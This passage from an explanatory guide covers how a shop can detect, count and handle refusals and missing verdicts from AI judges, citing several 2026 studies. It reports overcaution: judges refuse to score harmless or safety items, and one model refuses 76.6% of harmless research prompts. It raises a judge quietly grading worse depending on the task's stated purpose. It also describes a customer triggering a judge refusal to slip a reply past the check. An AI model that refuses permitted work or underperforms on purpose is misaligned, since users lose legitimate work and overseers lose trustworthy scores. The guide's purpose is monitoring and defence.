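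Blocks are easy to overlook. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) notes that providers label them differently: Anthropic returns "refusal", services compatible with OpenAI's return "content_filter", and Google returns "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". A program that recognizes only one of these labels will miss blocks from the other providers. A block can also arrive as a normal, successful response, so a monitor that counts server errors won't detect it.

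Researchers disagree on how to count refusals and missing verdicts. JudgeSense measures whether a judge gives the same verdict when its instructions are reworded. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares 33 systems that detect harmful text.

| Outcome | BELLS-O | JudgeSense |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's block | Counts as a verdict of "harmful" | Left out and reported separately |
| Written refusal | Left out | Counts as disagreement |
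| Unreadable answer | Left out | Counts as disagreement |

Both treatments of blocks make sense. In BELLS-O, the question is whether a text is harmful, so a block by a safety filter counts as an answer. Most judges decide something else. In one JudgeSense task, the judge chooses the more relevant of two passages, and a block doesn't show which one that is. The shop's judge decides whether a reply is good, so the shop should treat a block as a missing verdict, as JudgeSense does.

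Whether blocks and refusals are scored or left out can change the results considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of the harmless requests in BELLS-O that are written in the style of a jailbreak when Waibl and colleagues counted blocks as verdicts, but 3.5% when they left blocks out. For gpt-oss-20b, the measured detection rate on harmful replies rose by 7 points from an earlier run. They attribute the rise to leaving out written refusals instead of scoring them as misses.

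Unreadable answers often come from loose instructions or from a limit on the answer's length, which can cut off a judge that explains its reasoning first. One JudgeSense judge gave unreadable answers 33% of the time in one half of a comparison and 12% in the other, and some wordings of the instructions didn't require a one-word answer. A few judges replied "UNCLEAR" although the instructions didn't offer that option. If the shop wants to let its judge express doubt, it should add "can't tell" to the permitted answers and count it separately.

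A missing verdict can also cause later verdicts to be assigned to the wrong items if a program matches them by position. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent items to a judge in batches of 50, the judge returned eight too few answers for one batch. They rejected the batch and ran it again to avoid this error. The shop should give every reply an identifier and require the judge to repeat it with its verdict.

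### A judge that refuses everything can look consistent

On the JudgeSense passages, which concern COVID-19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a readable verdict in 583 of 1,000 calls. The provider reported a refusal in 249, and the other 168 answers were unreadable. Software that counted refusals as unreadable answers would report a formatting problem in 41.7% of calls. Excluding refusals, 22.4% of the judge's 751 answers were unreadable.

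On the same passages, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of calls and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Refusal rates can therefore differ even between judges from the same company.

JudgeSense scores a judge by the share of items on which it gives the same verdict under both wordings. If "refused" counted as a verdict, a judge that refused everything would get a perfect score. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore report three separate rates:

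- **Refusal rate:** the share of all calls that end in a refusal.
- **Refusal discordance rate:** the share of items refused under one wording but not the other.
- **Consistent refusal rate:** the share of items refused under both wordings.

The shop can use the same rates to compare two versions of a judge. If the 10 replies refused before an update are among the 25 refused after it, the consistent refusal rate is 10% and the discordance rate is 15%. The discordance rate can also reveal changes in what the judge refuses that don't change the overall refusal rate. If an update makes the judge stop refusing 10 replies about injuries and start refusing 10 others about fraud, it still refuses 10% of replies, but the discordance rate is 20%.

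Rewording can change whether a judge answers, so removing refusals may remove part of the effect a researcher wants to measure. Bellibatlu and colleagues give bounds for this reason. On the COVID-19 passages, Sonnet's consistency could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746. They also recalculated the results on the 187 of 250 items that all three Claude judges answered under both wordings, and the estimates barely changed. This is reassuring for those items but gives no information about the other 63.

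### Two items that no model was ever scored on

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports a smaller but longer-lasting version of the problem. The researchers used Claude to grade answers from their Brazilian Portuguese language model and several others on a scale from 1 to 10. The test had six safety items, and the judge refused to score two of them whatever the answer was. The software averaged the remaining four without a warning. The researchers later found the same gap in all eight earlier result files that used this test.

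The judge refused the same two of the six items for every model, so the averages were comparable but covered only four items. Manacá averaged 9.00 on those four and a rival model averaged 9.75. If each missing score could be anything from 1 to 10, Manacá's average over all six items would lie between 6.3 and 9.3, and the rival's between 6.8 and 9.8. These ranges mostly overlap, so the results don't show which model did better on the full test.

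Menezes and colleagues now print the number of scored items beside each average and count the judge's refusals for each model. They also recommend recording refusals item by item, which would have exposed this problem immediately. An overall refusal rate might not have revealed it, because two items are a tiny share of a large test.

### When the judge's failure looks like the agent's

A readable verdict can also hide a failure of the judge. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) studied how often 19 models refuse questions about biological research. Three judges labeled each answer, and one label was "non-responsive", for answers that were off-topic, cut off or empty.

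The usual panel was unavailable for a side experiment, so the researchers assembled a substitute. One of its judges, Palmyra X5, labeled 1,335 of 2,298 answers (58.1%) non-responsive. The other two gave that label to 17.3% and 10.5% of the same answers. When the researchers read the affected answers, they found long technical texts. The judge had recorded its own failures as non-responses from the models.

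The panel's voting rule made this failure more harmful. The majority label won, but if all three judges disagreed, the panel recorded the most restrictive label. "Non-responsive" ranked as the most restrictive, so the faulty judge alone decided the result in those cases. Weidener and colleagues then stopped counting "non-responsive" as a refusal in the side experiment. They report that the main patterns held under either definition of refusal and that the fault did not affect the main panel.

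Comparing how often each judge uses each label would catch this, but tracking the no-verdict rate wouldn't, because every answer had a valid label. The shop has only one judge, so it can instead check whether the share of replies labeled "the agent refused" suddenly rises, then read a few of those replies.

### Monitoring refusals over time

The shop can monitor refusals with a fixed set of items, which can be part of its anchor set. These items could follow the design of RefusalBench, whose 141 main prompts form 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group set the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or other high-risk target. If a model refuses only some prompts in a group, the difference in risk is the likely reason.

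The shop could write 50 pairs of conversations in the same way. In one version the kettle arrived cracked, and in the other it also cut the customer's wrist. The order, the amount and the agent's reply stay the same. Half the pairs should have good replies and half bad ones, so the team can see whether the judge refuses to score bad replies more often. Every week, the software runs the judge on all 100 conversations and records which of the five outcomes each one produced.

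| What increases | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Missing verdicts on both sensitive and harmless items | An outage, a shorter answer limit or a changed answer format |
| Refusals on sensitive items only | A stricter model or safety filter |
| Refusals on live replies, but not on the fixed set | Customers are writing about different things |

Suppose the judge refused 2 of the 50 sensitive items last week, and this week refuses the same 2 and 7 more. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance that all seven would be new refusals would be 1 in 128. The team should still run the set again before acting, because some refusals vary at random. In BELLS-O, gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict on between 260 and 299 of 1,400 prompts in identical runs at temperature zero.

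Refusals can change sharply from one model version to the next. In RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Both refused every prompt in the highest-risk group, so an evaluation with only those prompts would have shown no change. A monitoring set therefore needs harmless items. The models were answering research questions, so these figures don't predict how often they would refuse as judges.

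Rewording the judge's instructions may not stop it from refusing. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts with two Claude models and three from other companies. The Claude models' overall refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while the others' varied by 27 to 87. But on harmless prompts alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate ranged from 42% to 62%, depending on the system prompt. Nearly all the Claude refusals in the main experiment had the same recorded reason, which suggests a standard policy or filter rather than case-by-case decisions.

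### What a gate should do without a verdict

Some missing verdicts need only a repair. The software can retry after a server error, and a longer answer limit can prevent cut-off answers. It should record the original outcome even when a retry succeeds, or the no-verdict rate will look lower than it is. For the verdicts that are still missing, the team has four main options:

| Response | Judge that scores tests | Judge that approves live replies |
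|---|---|---|
| Block | Safe, but stops harmless changes when the judge becomes stricter | Safe for the shop, but the customer has to wait |
| Allow | Lets through an agent whose worst replies make the judge refuse | Lets a customer avoid the check by triggering a refusal |
| Use a second judge | Quick, but mixes scores from judges with different error rates | Quick enough for most replies, at extra cost |
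| Ask a person | Most reliable, and affordable for small numbers | Most reliable, but slow and expensive at high volume |

**For tests**, nobody is waiting for an answer, so human review is usually best. At a no-verdict rate of 2%, the shop's suite of 200 trials leaves four replies to read. Before anyone reads them, the gate can check whether the missing verdicts could change the result. If the change would pass even with every missing verdict counted as a failure, the gate can let it through. If it would fail even with every missing verdict counted as a pass, the gate can block it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With a required pass rate of 80% and no allowance for sampling error, the judge's range of 81% to 91% before the update would pass, while its range of 72% to 97% afterward would need human labels.

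The gate should also set a maximum no-verdict rate, such as 5%. Above that, the team should fix or replace the judge before drawing conclusions from its scores. For example, gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict on 19.7% of one set of prompts, and Waibl and colleagues conclude that nobody could rely on a system with so many missing verdicts, even if the rest were accurate.

When a judge that approves live replies returns no verdict, a fallback rule decides whether the reply is sent. Sending it automatically is risky because customers control part of what the judge reads. A dishonest customer could add a violent threat to a refund request, hoping that the judge's provider would refuse to process it and the reply would go out unchecked. Blocking the reply removes this incentive, but then a threat posted in a product review that the agent reads for every kettle order could make the shop hold back every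 reply about kettles.

The shop could sensibly hold the reply, send it to a second judge, and pass it to a person if that judge also gives no verdict. At 40,000 messages a month, a no-verdict rate of 2% produces 800 held replies. Having people handle all of them at $2 each would cost $1,600 a month. If a second judge resolved 80%, people would read only 160, for $320. At a no-verdict rate of 25%, the same second judge would leave 2,000 for people to read, so the shop needs an alarm on the rate as well as a fallback.

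Allowing a reply without a verdict is reasonable only when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, such as in a message that confirms a delivery date. The code check on refund amounts should run whatever the judge does.

Before relying on the second judge, the team has to test it on replies that the main judge refused. Those replies are unusually difficult, so error rates measured on ordinary traffic may not apply. RefusalBench's faulty judge was a last-minute substitute, chosen because it was available. The team should also report the second judge's verdicts separately. A rise in refusals would send more replies to the second judge, and if it is more lenient, the combined pass rate could rise even though neither judge's standards had changed.

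### Poor work without a refusal

All these methods depend on noticing a missing verdict. A judge might also grade badly without refusing, for example when its safety training discourages the kind of work it was given. It would still return a pass or fail for every reply, so its no-verdict rate would be zero.

The team can look for this by changing only the stated purpose of the grading and checking whether the judge's accuracy changes. Such a test would need:

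- **Identical items with different stated purposes.** The judge could grade the same replies twice, once to "improve customer service" and once to "train an agent that pays fewer refunds". The rubric and the correct verdicts must stay the same.
- **Known answers.** People should label the replies in advance, and the set should include both good and bad ones. A careless judge that passed everything would get every good reply right.
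- **A measure of normal variation.** The team should repeat each version in random order, so that it doesn't mistake ordinary noise for an effect of the stated purpose.
- **A comparison judge.** If an older model shows the same gap, the new wording may simply be harder to follow.
- **A separate count of open refusals.** If the judge refuses more often under one purpose, the remaining replies are no longer comparable.

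Suppose the judge catches 80 of 100 bad replies under the neutral purpose and 65 under the other, with 18 caught only under the neutral purpose and 3 only under the other. If the purpose made no difference, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would happen about once in 1,300 tests. The result would show that the stated purpose affects the judge's accuracy, but not whether the judge is holding back effort, has taken the purpose as a hint to be more lenient, or is affected in some other way.

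Between such tests, the shop can add a few obviously bad replies to each batch and check that the judge fails them. The shop should also describe the task neutrally and give the judge an explicit way to decline. If the software rejects every refusal and demands a pass or fail, the judge may give a meaningless verdict, and the team will have no missing verdict to investigate.
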